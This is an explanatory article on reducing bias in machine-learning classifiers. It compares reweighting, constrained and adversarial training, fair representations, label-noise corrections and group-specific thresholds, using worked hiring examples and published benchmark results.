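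With the mislabelled records and $\eta = 1$, the first classifier accepts nobody in group B and 37.5% of all applicants, so $\lambda$ becomes 0.375. This multiplies group B's odds by 1.45, which is slightly too little to change the second classifier's decisions. The next step raises $\lambda$ to 0.75 and the factor to 2.12. The third classifier accepts group B's strong applicants, so $\Delta$ is zero and the weights stop changing.

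Jiang and Nachum also prove that a sufficiently flexible classifier approaches the true labels as the data grow, provided the weights use the right $\lambda$. The algorithm is not guaranteed to find that $\lambda$, since it stops as soon as the decisions satisfy the criterion. The theorem is also of little practical use when there are many features, because its bound on the error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(4+2D)}$ for $n$ examples and $D$ features. With ten features, halving the bound takes about 17 million times as much data, unless the data have a simpler underlying structure.

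### Results on benchmarks and digits

In 2019 Jiang and Nachum compared their method with an uncorrected model, a method that adjusts the finished model's outputs, and one that adds a fairness penalty to training. They used five datasets and four fairness criteria. Their method came closest to satisfying the criterion in 15 of the 20 combinations, although they could not readily apply the output adjustment in ten of them. These are their results for demographic parity, where a violation of zero would mean that the criterion holds exactly:

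| Dataset | Error, uncorrected | Error, reweighted | Violation, uncorrected | Violation, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 9.41% | 9.63% | 0.035 | 0.006 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 31.49% | 35.44% | 0.205 | 0.016 |
| Communities and Crime | 11.62% | 30.06% | 0.421 | 0.011 |
| German credit | 24.85% | 25.15% | 0.077 | 0.014 |
| Adult (income) | 14.15% | 16.51% | 0.117 | 0.004 |

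The errors are measured against the recorded labels, so they cannot show whether the method recovered the true ones. An increase in error from 12% to 30% on Communities and Crime could mean that the records were badly biased or that the correction made the model much worse at predicting the true labels.

Jiang and Nachum therefore ran an experiment with known true labels. They picked 20% of the MNIST training images at random and changed their labels to 2. An uncorrected classifier labeled 88.18% of the test images correctly. Accuracy was 94.05% with the fairness penalty and 96.16% with reweighting, which is close to the 97.85% of a classifier trained on the true labels.

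The digit experiment shows that reweighting can undo label bias without anyone identifying the wrong labels, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers told the algorithm the true proportion of 2s in the images, 10%, whereas an employer doesn't know what proportion of each group would succeed. The right label is also far clearer for a digit than for an applicant's file.

### When the true labels do not meet the criterion

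Kamiran and Calders's weights and the demographic parity version of Jiang and Nachum's method both push the groups towards equal rates. Whether this corrects the data depends on the true labels. In the worked example, accepting group B's strong applicants leads to fewer mistakes if managers mislabelled half of group B's successes, but more if the records are accurate. The weights are the same in both cases because the engineer calculates them from the same table.

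Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured the damage in simulated datasets of 10,000 people where every label was correct. The models predicted an event such as an illness. In one setting, a minority group made up 20% of the data, and 13.5% of its members had the illness, compared with 10% of the majority. Kamiran and Calders's weights roughly halved the gap in positive predictions between the groups, partly because the model missed more sick people in the minority. The share of minority cases missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group.

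The gap between the groups' miss rates also narrowed, but 74% of the narrowing came from the minority's rate getting worse. An engineer who checked only overall accuracy and the gap would have seen no harm, because accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points and a narrower gap usually counts as an improvement in fairness. The same thing happened with all six types of model tested, except that decision trees had almost no gap at first and the weights created one.

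Small groups suffer most because of how the weights work. In a logistic regression that uses group membership, they shift the logarithm of each person's odds by

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} - \log\frac{P(Y=1 \mid g)}{P(Y=0 \mid g)},$$

which moves every group towards the overall rate. A large group largely determines that rate itself, so it moves little. In the simulations, the shift for the group with more illness was −0.26 when it was the minority but only −0.07 when it was the majority.

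These results do not show that reweighting always harms patients. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, for which members of ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened. If the records miss many of their cases, the group will appear healthier than it is, and the weights will correctly raise its predicted risk. Telling this case from one where reweighting does harm requires the outside evidence described in the previous section.

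### Choosing a method in practice

An engineer can also search for weights that work well on a particular dataset instead of calculating them with a formula. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) does this with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters the best candidates found so far. Each candidate is a set of weights, one for every combination of group and label. The paper compares the evolved weights with Kamiran and Calders's weights and with equal weights on 11 datasets, scoring each method by the range and quality of the trade-offs it offers between predictive performance and fairness.

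The evolved weights did significantly better than both alternatives on ten datasets when the goals were accuracy and demographic parity, but on only two when the fairness goal was to keep each group's miss rate close to the overall rate. Kamiran and Calders's weights were not significantly better than equal weights for either fairness goal. The scoring favours the search because it tried 1,000 sets of weights per run, while Kamiran and Calders's formula supplied one set, with which the researchers retrained the model using 1,000 random seeds. The search also optimised performance on the recorded labels, so it may find weights that reproduce label bias effectively.

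Xiao and colleagues report that methods that correct the data work with any type of model but generally reduce bias less than methods that adjust a finished model's outputs. Few comparisons cover the whole field. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) counts hundreds of methods for reducing bias and notes that researchers often compare new methods with only a few others, most of them from 2016 to 2019. Practitioners report trouble finding a method that suits their case.

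Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, found 204 GitHub projects that used one of 13 fairness software libraries, but about 71% were tutorials or experiments. In the 60 projects that addressed a real problem, changes to the training procedure made up 44.8% of the corrections, changes to the data 37.9% and changes to a finished model's outputs 17.2%. Resampling and reweighting alone accounted for 20.7%. Companies rarely publish the code behind their hiring or lending models, so their practice may differ.

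## How can the training procedure be changed to reduce bias?

An engineer can also keep the records unchanged and change the training objective. In the worked example, ordinary training produces a classifier that rejects everyone in group B because doing so makes the fewest mistakes on the managers' records. Training would produce a different classifier if the engineer excluded those that select the groups at very different rates, or specified how the managers' labels are wrong.

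One of the main methods for reducing bias during training works with almost any classifier. Ferrara (2026) therefore goes too far in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* in saying that the main drawback of these methods is that they work only with particular kinds of model.

### Minimising error under a fairness constraint

The simplest change is to add a penalty to the training objective, so that a classifier pays for its mistakes and also for the gap between groups. The engineer has to guess how large the penalty should be. Constrained learning avoids the guess: the engineer states the largest acceptable gap, and the algorithm finds the penalty that achieves it. For demographic parity, the problem is

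$$\min_h P(h(X) \neq Y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |s_A(h) - s_B(h)| \le \epsilon,$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the groups' selection rates under classifier $h$. If the gap must be zero, the penalised objective is

$$L(h,\lambda) = P(h(X) \neq Y) + \lambda\,(s_A(h) - s_B(h)).$$

The number $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, sets the price of the gap. Suppose a mistake costs 1. Group B makes up a quarter of the applicants, so accepting one of its members saves $\lambda/0.25$, while accepting a member of group A costs an extra $\lambda/0.75$. With the mislabelled records and $\lambda = 0.1$, the average costs per applicant are:

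| Group | Record | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| A | Weak | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| B | Strong | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B | Weak | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The rule that minimizes the training objective accepts strong applicants from both groups, which closes the gap and reduces the true error to 20%. Any $\lambda$ between 0.05 and 0.2 leads to the same decisions.

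Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* how to find the multipliers with any learning method that accepts weighted examples, since the costs are equivalent to weights. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a recorded success in group B gets a weight of 1.4 and a recorded failure gets 0.6. If the saving for group B exceeded 1, the algorithm would treat the group's recorded failures as successes.

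Their algorithm compares each group's selection rate with the overall rate and gives a multiplier to each condition, such as "group B's rate is not too low". It then runs as follows:

1. Give each condition $k$ a score $\theta_k$ of zero.
2. Turn the scores into multipliers, $\lambda_k = C e^{\theta_k} / (1 + \sum_j e^{\theta_j})$, where $C$ is a cap on their total.
3. Use the multipliers to calculate the cost of accepting and rejecting each person in the data, and train a classifier to minimise the total cost.
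4. Average all the classifiers trained so far, and all the multipliers.
5. Check how much a different classifier, or different multipliers, could improve on these averages. If the answer is less than a chosen tolerance, stop and return the averaged classifier.
6. Otherwise, change each score in proportion to how far the latest classifier violated that condition, and return to step 2.

Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a game in which one player picks the classifier to make $L$ small and the other picks the multipliers to make it large. The algorithm stops near an equilibrium, where neither player can gain much by changing its choice.

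### Why the result is a randomised classifier

An averaged classifier picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each applicant and uses its decision. This is most clearly needed when the groups differ. Suppose the records are accurate, but worse schools have left group B with 200 strong applicants and 800 weak ones. A rule that gives the same decision to everyone with the same group and record can select 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of group B, but only 0%, 50% or 100% of group A. Such a rule can therefore satisfy demographic parity only by accepting everyone, with an error of 54.5%, or no one, with an error of 45.5%.

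Randomly switching between two rules does much better. The classifier uses the first rule 62.5% of the time, accepting only the strong applicants from both groups. Otherwise, it accepts group A's strong applicants and everyone in group B. On average, it selects half of each group, with an error of 24.5%, compared with 20% without the constraint.

The algorithm finds this mixture by repeatedly adjusting $\lambda$ and retraining. When $\lambda$ is below 0.15, training produces a classifier that rejects all of group B's weak applicants. Group B's selection rate is then too low, so the algorithm raises $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is above 0.15, the classifier accepts all of them and the rate is too high, so the algorithm lowers $\lambda$. The average of the classifiers from all rounds satisfies the constraint well, although no single classifier does.

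The drawback of the randomised classifier is that two applicants from group B with identical weak records may get different decisions by chance. An engineer who can't accept this can use Agarwal and colleagues' second method, which tries a grid of multiplier values and keeps the single classifier with the best trade-off. With two groups, the grid covers one multiplier for demographic parity and two for equalized odds. With four groups, it would cover three and six, which they consider too much computation. *FIFA* (2022) gives another reason to prefer the grid for large models: the randomised version has to store every classifier in the mixture.

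Both versions need each person's group during training but not when making decisions. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, the randomised classifier's error approaches the lowest possible under the constraint. The fairness guarantee depends on the amount of data from each group, so it is weakest for the smallest group. *BiMi Sheets* warns that in a widely available version of the software, the gap between two groups can be twice the limit the user enters, because the limit applies to each group's distance from the overall rate.

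### Tests of constrained learning

In 2018, Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with reweighting, relabelling and adjusting a finished model's outputs on four datasets about income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. Their method generally matched or beat the others. Reweighting often left a substantial gap between groups, while adjusting the outputs closed the gap but sometimes caused more errors. The researchers measured all errors against the recorded labels.

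Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, removed or mislabelled members of the disadvantaged group in the training data, then tested the models on unaltered data. They tried 100 combinations of removal rates for successful and unsuccessful members, and ten levels of mislabelling. Many fairness methods became less accurate and less fair as the bias grew, and ordinary logistic regression was often fairer. The randomised method of Agarwal and colleagues stayed stable, as did the reweighting methods of Kamiran and Calders and of Jiang and Nachum.

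The prejudice remover, which penalises the information that predictions carry about group membership, performed badly in tests. The user sets the strength of the penalty in advance. On the COMPAS data, some of the method's results were so poor that they fell outside the researchers' plots. This is evidence only against the prejudice remover, since penalties can take many other forms. The tests also treat the original labels as correct, which is doubtful for COMPAS.

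Constrained learning assumes that a good classifier for the desired distribution would satisfy the chosen criterion. The algorithm enforces the criterion even if that assumption is wrong. This danger is greater for criteria that use the label. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) shows this with a small example. Group A has 400 people with correct labels. Group B has 600, and a quarter of its labels are wrong, with errors in both directions. Group membership is not an input to the classifier.

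Without a constraint, the rule with the fewest errors on these records identifies all the true successes in group A and two-thirds of those in group B. The best single rule that satisfies equal opportunity on the records identifies only half of the true successes in group A and still two-thirds of those in group B. The constraint makes group A worse off without helping group B, even though the two groups have equal true positive rates when measured on the records.

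A fairness constraint can also harm people within the group it is meant to help. If a classifier cannot use sex directly, it can select more women only by favouring features that are common among women. Grabowicz and colleagues cite research showing that a hiring model might then select long-haired women over equally qualified women with short hair.

### Adversarial training

Demographic parity means that a classifier's decisions are independent of a person's group. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, pursue this by training two models. The predictor estimates the label from a person's features, and the adversary estimates the person's group from the predictor's output. The predictor is trained to be accurate while making the group harder for the adversary to estimate.

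For equalized odds, the adversary receives the recorded label as well as the model's predictions. It can then guess the group more accurately than it could from the label alone only if the predictions contain additional information about the group. For equal opportunity, the adversary trains only on data from people with a positive label.

At each step, the adversary changes its weights to reduce its own loss $L_A$. The predictor, whose loss is $L_P$, moves its weights $W$ in the opposite direction to

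$$\nabla_W L_P - \mathrm{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A} \nabla_W L_P - \alpha \nabla_W L_A.$$

A gradient $\nabla_W$ is the direction of weight change that increases a loss fastest. The first term makes the predictor more accurate. The second removes the part of that change that lies along the adversary's gradient, because that part might help the adversary. The third makes the adversary's guesses worse, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly.

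In an artificial example, Zhang and colleagues gave the predictor a person's group and a measurement correlated with it. An ordinary model gave each a weight of about 0.7. A model trained with an adversary gave the measurement a weight of 0.6 and the group a weight of −0.6, which cancelled the information about the group in the measurement. The model could not have made this correction if the group had been removed from its inputs.

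Their test on the Adult income data in 2018 brought the groups' error rates close together, while accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%:

| Error rate | Women, ordinary | Women, adversarial | Men, ordinary | Men, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners predicted to have a high income | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| High earners missed | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The gap closed mainly because the model missed more high-earning men, while the share of high-earning women it missed barely changed. An employer using such a model to find good candidates would have equalised the groups' chances mostly by overlooking more good men.

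Zhang and colleagues prove that the predictor satisfies the criterion if training converges, the adversary is optimal, and the adversary still does no better with the predictions than without them. Their proof that this last condition holds relies on mathematical assumptions that neural networks usually don't meet. They also found training hard to get right in practice. At first their model often came closer to demographic parity than to the equalized odds they wanted, and they had to increase $\alpha$ gradually to correct this.

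### Fair representations

An adversary that receives only one model's predictions does not prevent bias in other models trained on the same data. A fair representation is a new version of the data, for anyone to train on, that hides group membership but keeps other useful information. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) imagined an impartial party producing this version and giving it to companies that care only about accuracy.

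Their method describes each person by their similarity to a set of invented people, called prototypes. Someone with features $x$ belongs to prototype $k$ with a probability that falls with the distance between $x$ and the prototype. Training chooses the prototypes to minimise

$$L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y,$$

where the constants $A_z$, $A_x$ and $A_y$ set the importance of three goals. $L_z$ adds up the differences between the groups' average probabilities of belonging to each prototype. $L_x$ measures how badly the prototypes reconstruct the original features, and $L_y$ how badly they predict the recorded labels. If $L_z$ is zero, any score that is a weighted sum of the prototype probabilities has the same average in both groups.

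In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) replaced the prototypes with neural networks. An encoder turns each person's features into a list of numbers. From this list, a classifier predicts the label, an optional decoder reconstructs the features, and an adversary predicts the group. Training alternates between updating the encoder, classifier and decoder to reduce a weighted sum of the classifier's error, the reconstruction error and the adversary's success, and updating the adversary to increase its success.

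The adversary takes the representation itself as input, which makes a stronger guarantee possible. Suppose a company trains a classifier on the representation that accepts 50% of group A and 20% of group B. An adversary could copy its decisions, guessing "group A" for everyone accepted and "group B" for everyone rejected. It would be right about 50% of group A and 80% of group B. These rates add up to 130%, compared with 100% for blind guessing, and the 30-point difference equals the gap in selection rates. The best possible adversary must do at least as well, so its success sets an upper limit on the gap for every classifier that uses the representation. But the adversary used in training may be weaker than the best possible one, so a later classifier can be less fair than the training suggested.

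### Why hiding the group does not repair the labels

All these methods still train the classifier to predict the recorded labels. Hiding the group stops the classifier from applying different rules to the two groups, but the rule it learns for everyone may be wrong.

In the worked example, half of each group has a strong record, so a representation that contains only "strong" or "weak" completely hides an applicant's group. As explained earlier, a classifier that pools the groups this way still accepts all strong applicants after managers mislabel half of group B's successes.

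If group B makes up 80% of the applicants instead of 25%, the recorded success rate among strong applicants is 48% (a fifth of them at 80% and four-fifths at 40%). The classifier rejects everyone in both groups, including every strong applicant, yet demographic parity holds exactly and the adversary gets no information about anyone's group.

Adversarial debiasing methods assume that group membership should make no difference to predictions and that the labels, pooled across groups, are accurate enough to learn from. They need group membership during training, but not an estimate of how often labels are wrong. Equalized odds requires giving the adversary the label as well, which doesn't help if the label is biased.

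### Training with the group and averaging it out

Hiding the group from the start has another cost: in the loan example, a model that could not see race used postcodes instead. Grabowicz and colleagues therefore let the model use race during training and remove its influence afterwards:

1. Train a model $\hat{y}(x,z)$ on all the features $x$ and the protected attribute $z$, without any fairness condition.
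2. For each person, calculate the prediction for every possible value of $z$ and take a weighted average, $\hat{y}^*(x) = \sum_{z'} \pi(z')\,\hat{y}(x,z')$. Choose weights $\pi$ that minimise the error on the training data and are the same for everyone.

In the loan example, the full model learns the discriminating clerks' rule, $b - x + z$. It does not use the postcode, which adds no information because race already explains the difference. Averaging replaces $z$ with a constant, which is zero in this example, and leaves $b - x$, the fair clerks' rule. The bank does not need to know a new applicant's race, because it calculates the prediction for every race. Grabowicz and colleagues classify the method as post-processing because the averaging happens after training.

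One way to reduce bias is to train the model with each person's group as an input, then average the predictions it gives for that person under each possible group. This provably recovers the fair rule, up to a constant, when discrimination adds an amount that depends only on the group. Researchers also tested the method where the proof does not apply. They changed the labels of half the blond men in a set of celebrity photographs to "not blond", and added coloured boxes to the pictures to show the model each person's gender. Averaging the predictions for the two colours brought the error close to that of a model trained on correct labels. A model trained without the boxes did badly on blond men, apparently because it inferred gender from the face and hair.

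Grabowicz and colleagues regard the unknown constant as practically irrelevant because it affects everyone equally. That is reasonable for comparing interest rates, but the constant can matter when decisions depend on a fixed cut-off. If group B makes up 80% of the applicants, their method still predicts a 48% chance of success for strong applicants, as before, and the classifier rejects them all.

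The method also removes any real difference between groups that the other features do not explain. Someone must judge which features are fair to use, and the engineer has to correct any that prejudice has distorted, such as a manager's rating, before applying the method.

### Correcting the loss for known label errors

An engineer who knows how often labels are wrong can train a model to minimize its errors on the true labels without identifying which labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues do this by using the label error rates to correct both the loss function and the fairness constraint.

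Let $\ell_1$ be the cost of a decision if the person would truly succeed and $\ell_0$ the cost if they would fail. If managers mislabel a fraction $\nu$ of group B's successes and none of its failures, the engineer charges $\ell_0$ for each recorded failure and

$$\frac{\ell_1 - \nu\,\ell_0}{1-\nu}$$

for each recorded success. A true success keeps its label with probability $1-\nu$ and otherwise incurs $\ell_0$, so its average charge is $\ell_1$, as it should be.

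With $\nu = 0.5$, the loss for a recorded success is $2\ell_1 - \ell_0$, which is −1 for accepting the person and 2 for rejecting them. Accepting group B's 500 strong applicants gives a total loss of $200 \times (-1) + 300 \times 1 = 100$, and rejecting them gives $200 \times 2 = 400$. Both totals equal the number of true mistakes, although the calculation uses only the biased records.

The correction becomes unstable when most labels are wrong. At $\nu = 0.9$, the loss on each recorded success is $10\ell_1 - 9\ell_0$, so a few recorded successes can determine the result. The correction also requires knowing the error rates, although a second method from Wang and colleagues relaxes this requirement.

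### Writing down how the bias arose

Adriaensen and colleagues let the user describe the bias in a short program. In one example, a rule is that 10% of people in poor neighbourhoods who could repay a loan do not get one. Other rules can add random mistakes or discrimination in favour of a group. A neural network estimates the true label, and the program turns this estimate into a probability for the recorded label. Training adjusts the network until the program's output fits the records.

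In the worked example, the program would multiply the network's estimates for group B by 0.5. The records show success rates of 40% for strong applicants and 10% for weak ones, so the network has to learn the true rates of 80% and 20%. The employer then discards the program and uses the network alone. If new applicants' features will also be distorted, the employer keeps a program that lists the possible true features and averages the predictions for them.

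Because of the identification problem described earlier, the system cannot estimate the bias rate from the same records, so the user needs background knowledge or a small sample with both true and recorded labels.

A rough estimate of the rate of label bias may be enough. When Adriaensen and colleagues added label bias at a rate of 30% to synthetic data, small errors in the assumed rate made little difference. In the worked example, the classifier accepts group B's strong applicants and rejects its weak ones at any assumed rate above 20% and up to 60%. But it would make the same decisions if the managers' records were accurate, and those decisions would then be wrong.

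A stronger test used data on 856 students. Annotators whom researchers had primed against male students predicted who would pass an exam. Models were trained on these predictions and tested on the actual results. The new system predicted passes better than either massaging or a method that adjusts a finished model, though not as well as a model trained on the actual results. When the models were tested on the annotators' predictions instead, the older methods appeared better, so an engineer with only biased labels would have picked the wrong method.

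The system received the correct bias rates, which gave it an advantage in this comparison. Simpler programs that left out some kinds of bias did even better, possibly because only 149 students failed and there was too little data to estimate every rate well.

### Training without group data

Everything so far requires group membership during training, and many organisations don't have it. In 2018 Agarwal and colleagues called fairness without it an open problem. A common approach is to protect whichever part of the population the model serves worst:

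$$\min_h \; \max_{S} \; \text{error of } h \text{ on } S,$$

where $S$ ranges over all subgroups above a chosen size, or all those that the features can describe. In practice, training gives more weight to the examples that the current model predicts badly, retrains, and repeats.

Giving more weight to examples with high errors during training suits data in which a group is under-represented but accurately labelled. If a speech recogniser fails on a small group of speakers, it will make large errors on their recordings, so those recordings will get more weight. The engineer has to choose the size of the smallest subgroup worth protecting but doesn't have to specify which group it is.

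However, wrong labels also cause high errors, and the algorithm cannot distinguish them from hard cases. Suppose a classifier's only input is whether an applicant's record is strong or weak, and managers have mislabelled half of group B's successes as failures. Ordinary training produces a classifier that accepts all strong applicants, which is the correct rule. Its error against the recorded labels is 20% in group A but 35% in group B, so group B appears worse served.

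Rejecting everyone would lower group B's recorded error to 25%. A mixture that rejects strong applicants 37.5% of the time minimizes the worst-group recorded error, at 31% for both groups, but raises the true error in both from 20% to 31%. If the features also reveal who belongs to group B, the algorithm can reject everyone in that group, giving it a recorded error of 25% and a true error of 50%.

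## How can a finished model's decisions be corrected?

An employer that buys its hiring model from a vendor usually can't change the training data or the training procedure. But it receives a score for each applicant and can choose the cut-off for a high enough score, which engineers call a threshold. They call any correction to a finished model's outputs post-processing.

In the worked example, a model trained on the records in which managers mislabelled half of group B's successes scores group A's strong and weak applicants 0.8 and 0.2, and group B's 0.4 and 0.1. As explained earlier, this bias keeps group B's applicants in the right order, so the group only needs a lower threshold. With 0.5 for group A and anything between 0.1 and 0.4 for group B, the employer accepts the strong applicants from both. (For an American employer, the ban on group-specific cut-offs described earlier may rule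 this out.)

### Choosing the thresholds

An engineer who knew how many labels were wrong could calculate group B's threshold directly. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to choose thresholds without that knowledge, by requiring the decisions to satisfy equal opportunity or equalized odds on the records. The engineer needs only a count of people with each combination of score, group and recorded label. Once the thresholds are set, each decision depends only on the applicant's score and group.

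Every threshold gives each group a false positive rate, which we can plot horizontally, and a true positive rate, which we can plot vertically. As the threshold falls, the group's point moves from (0, 0), where the rule accepts nobody, to (1, 1), where it accepts everybody. This path is the ROC curve, and a higher curve means the score separates successes from failures better. With only two scores per group, each curve in the example has one point between its ends. Measured on the records, accepting only strong applicants gives (0.2, 0.8) in group A and (0.4, 0.8) in group B.

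Equal opportunity requires the two points to be at the same height, and they already are. Accepting the strong applicants makes the fewest mistakes on the records of any rule that satisfies equal opportunity here, so the method finds the right thresholds. It succeeds because managers mislabelled the same share of strong and weak successes, which leaves the true positive rate unchanged. When scores vary continuously, one fixed threshold per group is always enough for equal opportunity.

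Equalized odds requires the groups to share a point, which fixed thresholds often cannot achieve, but randomising helps. If the employer applies one threshold to some applicants at random and another to the rest, the result lies on the straight line between the two thresholds' points. A group can therefore reach any point between its curve and the diagonal, once straight lines have filled in any dips in the curve. The shared point must lie in the region that all groups can reach. With continuous scores, two thresholds per group are enough. The employer accepts everyone above the upper one, rejects everyone below the lower one, and accepts those in between with a fixed probability.

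In the example, group B's curve lies below group A's, so the best shared point is (0.4, 0.8). To reach it, the employer must accept only 1,400 of group A's 1,500 strong applicants and 400 of its 1,500 weak ones, chosen at random. Mistakes in group B fall from 500 to 200, but mistakes in group A rise from 600 to 900, so the true error stays at 27.5%. Group B's false positive rate looks high only because some successes among its strong applicants are mislabelled, so this bias affects equalized odds more than equal opportunity.

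Their own test used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the group. They assumed that a loan was profitable if the borrower had at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account, and compared each rule with the most profitable set of thresholds:

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
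| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With the same threshold for everyone, among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely to qualify than White or Asian people. Equalized odds cost the lender more than equal opportunity because the scores were less accurate for some groups, and the lender had to classify everyone as poorly as the group that was hardest to classify. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because the lender bears the cost of poor predictions and is able to improve them.

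### When the bias changes the order

Group thresholds cannot repair a wrong ranking. In the earlier case, managers mislabel 90% of the successes among group B's strong applicants and none among its weak ones, so the strong applicants score 0.08 and the weak ones 0.20. Of the rules that satisfy equal opportunity on these records, the one with the fewest recorded mistakes accepts every weak applicant and no strong ones in group B, and 89% of the strong applicants in group A. The recorded true positive rate is 71% in both groups, so the classifier looks fair to the engineer, but it accepts only 20% of the people in group B who would succeed. It misclassifies 800 of the group's 1,000 members, whereas rejecting them all would misclassify 500.

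Policing can also produce a wrong ranking. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend again, but more likely to be arrested again. A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood therefore gives the higher risk score to the person who is less likely to offend. If both people belong to the same racial group, a threshold for that group cannot correct their order. Retraining the model without the neighbourhood could help, but a customer who has bought a finished model cannot do that.

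### Is it better to build fairness into training?

Even when the labels are right, correcting a model afterwards might give worse results than training it to be fair. Hardt and colleagues prove that the results are at most slightly worse if the model's scores are close to the true probabilities. Among people with the same group and label, the share whose score is above a threshold can differ from the share whose true probability is above it. Let $d$ be the largest such difference across all groups, labels and thresholds. If the loss from a mistake is at most 1, the corrected model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible under equalized odds by at most $2\sqrt{2}\,d$.

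Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, objected that real models may not come close enough. They constructed a case in which half of all people succeed and two features predict who will. With convenient numbers, group membership matches the outcome 90% of the time and the other feature matches it 80% of the time. When the two disagree, group membership is more often right, so the classifier with the fewest errors uses it alone, accepting everyone in one group and no one in the other. An engineer who has only those decisions can satisfy equalized odds only by ignoring them, which gives an error of 50%. A rule based on the other feature would satisfy the criterion with an error of 20%.

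This failure disappears if the model reports accurate probabilities. People in the favoured group would score 0.97 or 0.69, depending on the other feature, and people in the other group 0.31 or 0.03. A threshold of 0.8 for the favoured group and 0.2 for the other then reproduces the better rule. But Woodworth and colleagues give a second case, where the engineer restricts the model to very few features to avoid memorising the data. Such a model may keep group membership and drop every other feature, and no threshold can then recover the lost information. They conclude that fairness has to be built into training, and propose a further correction afterwards on fresh data.

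Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether such cases arise in practice. They compared 20 methods, consisting of four standard types of model, alone and combined with five ways of correcting the data or the training. They trained each method with 50 random settings in each of 11 scenarios, or 11,000 models in total. The six datasets had between 49,000 and 2.3 million records, mostly from the US Census Bureau, with groups defined by race.

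Earlier comparisons had often been unfair to post-processing. A rival method might start from a better model, or might be allowed to leave a small gap between groups while post-processing had to close it completely. To account for the difference in models, Cruz and Hardt "unprocessed" each one by choosing the group thresholds that make the fewest errors with no fairness constraint. This shows how good the model's scores are. They then took the most accurate model in each scenario and adjusted its thresholds to allow gaps of various sizes.

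At every gap size, that one model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error. Post-processing also took little computation, whereas the randomised method of Agarwal and colleagues took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. In one example, allowing error rates to differ by 0.05 removed the need to randomise.

For tabular data with reliable labels, this is a convincing answer to Woodworth and colleagues. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) supports it with a different technique that adjusts a finished model's predictions and matches fairness training almost exactly. Fairness training can still be useful, because on three of the five main census datasets the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method or on data corrected by one. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and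 their result does not help an organisation that is not allowed to use different thresholds for different groups.

### When the correction helps and when it harms

Cruz and Hardt used large datasets and chose thresholds on records that the models had not trained on. Narla (2026) tested a more ordinary use of the method in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, with eight evaluations of ThresholdOptimizer, a widely available program for setting group thresholds. The evaluations covered subjects such as reoffending, income, lending and education, and two used the same law school data. The program chose its thresholds on the same records used to train the models.

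Narla measured the gap between the selection rates of the most and least selected groups. Where it was above 0.2 at the start, imposing demographic parity narrowed it in 9 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. Where it was below 0.05, the correction widened it in 3 of 4. Some of these results changed when he repeated the measurement without groups of fewer than 30 test records, or chose the thresholds on held-out records:

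| Data and model | Gap before and after | Repeated measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Law school, gradient boosting | 0.351 → 0.030 | Not needed |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.385 → 0.187 without small groups |
| Census income, gradient boosting | 0.302 → 0.373 | 0.302 → 0.078 without small groups |
| School maths, random forest | 0.235 → 0.363 | 0.235 → 0.007 with held-out records |
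| Farm loans, gradient boosting | 0.009 → 0.031 | None reported |

The COMPAS test data included only one Native American defendant, so a single decision could move that group's selection rate from 0 to 100%. The random forest had memorised its training records, so thresholds fitted to those records did not work well on new ones. All five failures among the large gaps disappeared under one of the two checks, which suggests that poor measurement or poor fitting caused them.

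The count of 3 in 4 overstates the evidence of harm where the gap was already small. The four combinations come from two datasets, and the largest increase was about two percentage points. Two of the three increases were between types of business applying for farm loans, and business types are not protected groups. Checking the gap before correcting it is sensible, but Narla's cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.05 need to be tested on more data.

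A more serious harm appeared in consumer lending, even though the gap statistics looked good. Before correction, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Afterward, the ratio was 0.97. But the corrected model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income band, up from under 4%, although only 20% actually defaulted. Part of the increase may come from the program's settings, which gave equal weight to accuracy among defaulters and among people who repaid. The uncorrected model used an ordinary threshold, so comparing the two models doesn't show how much of the increase came from these settings and how much from the fairness constraint.

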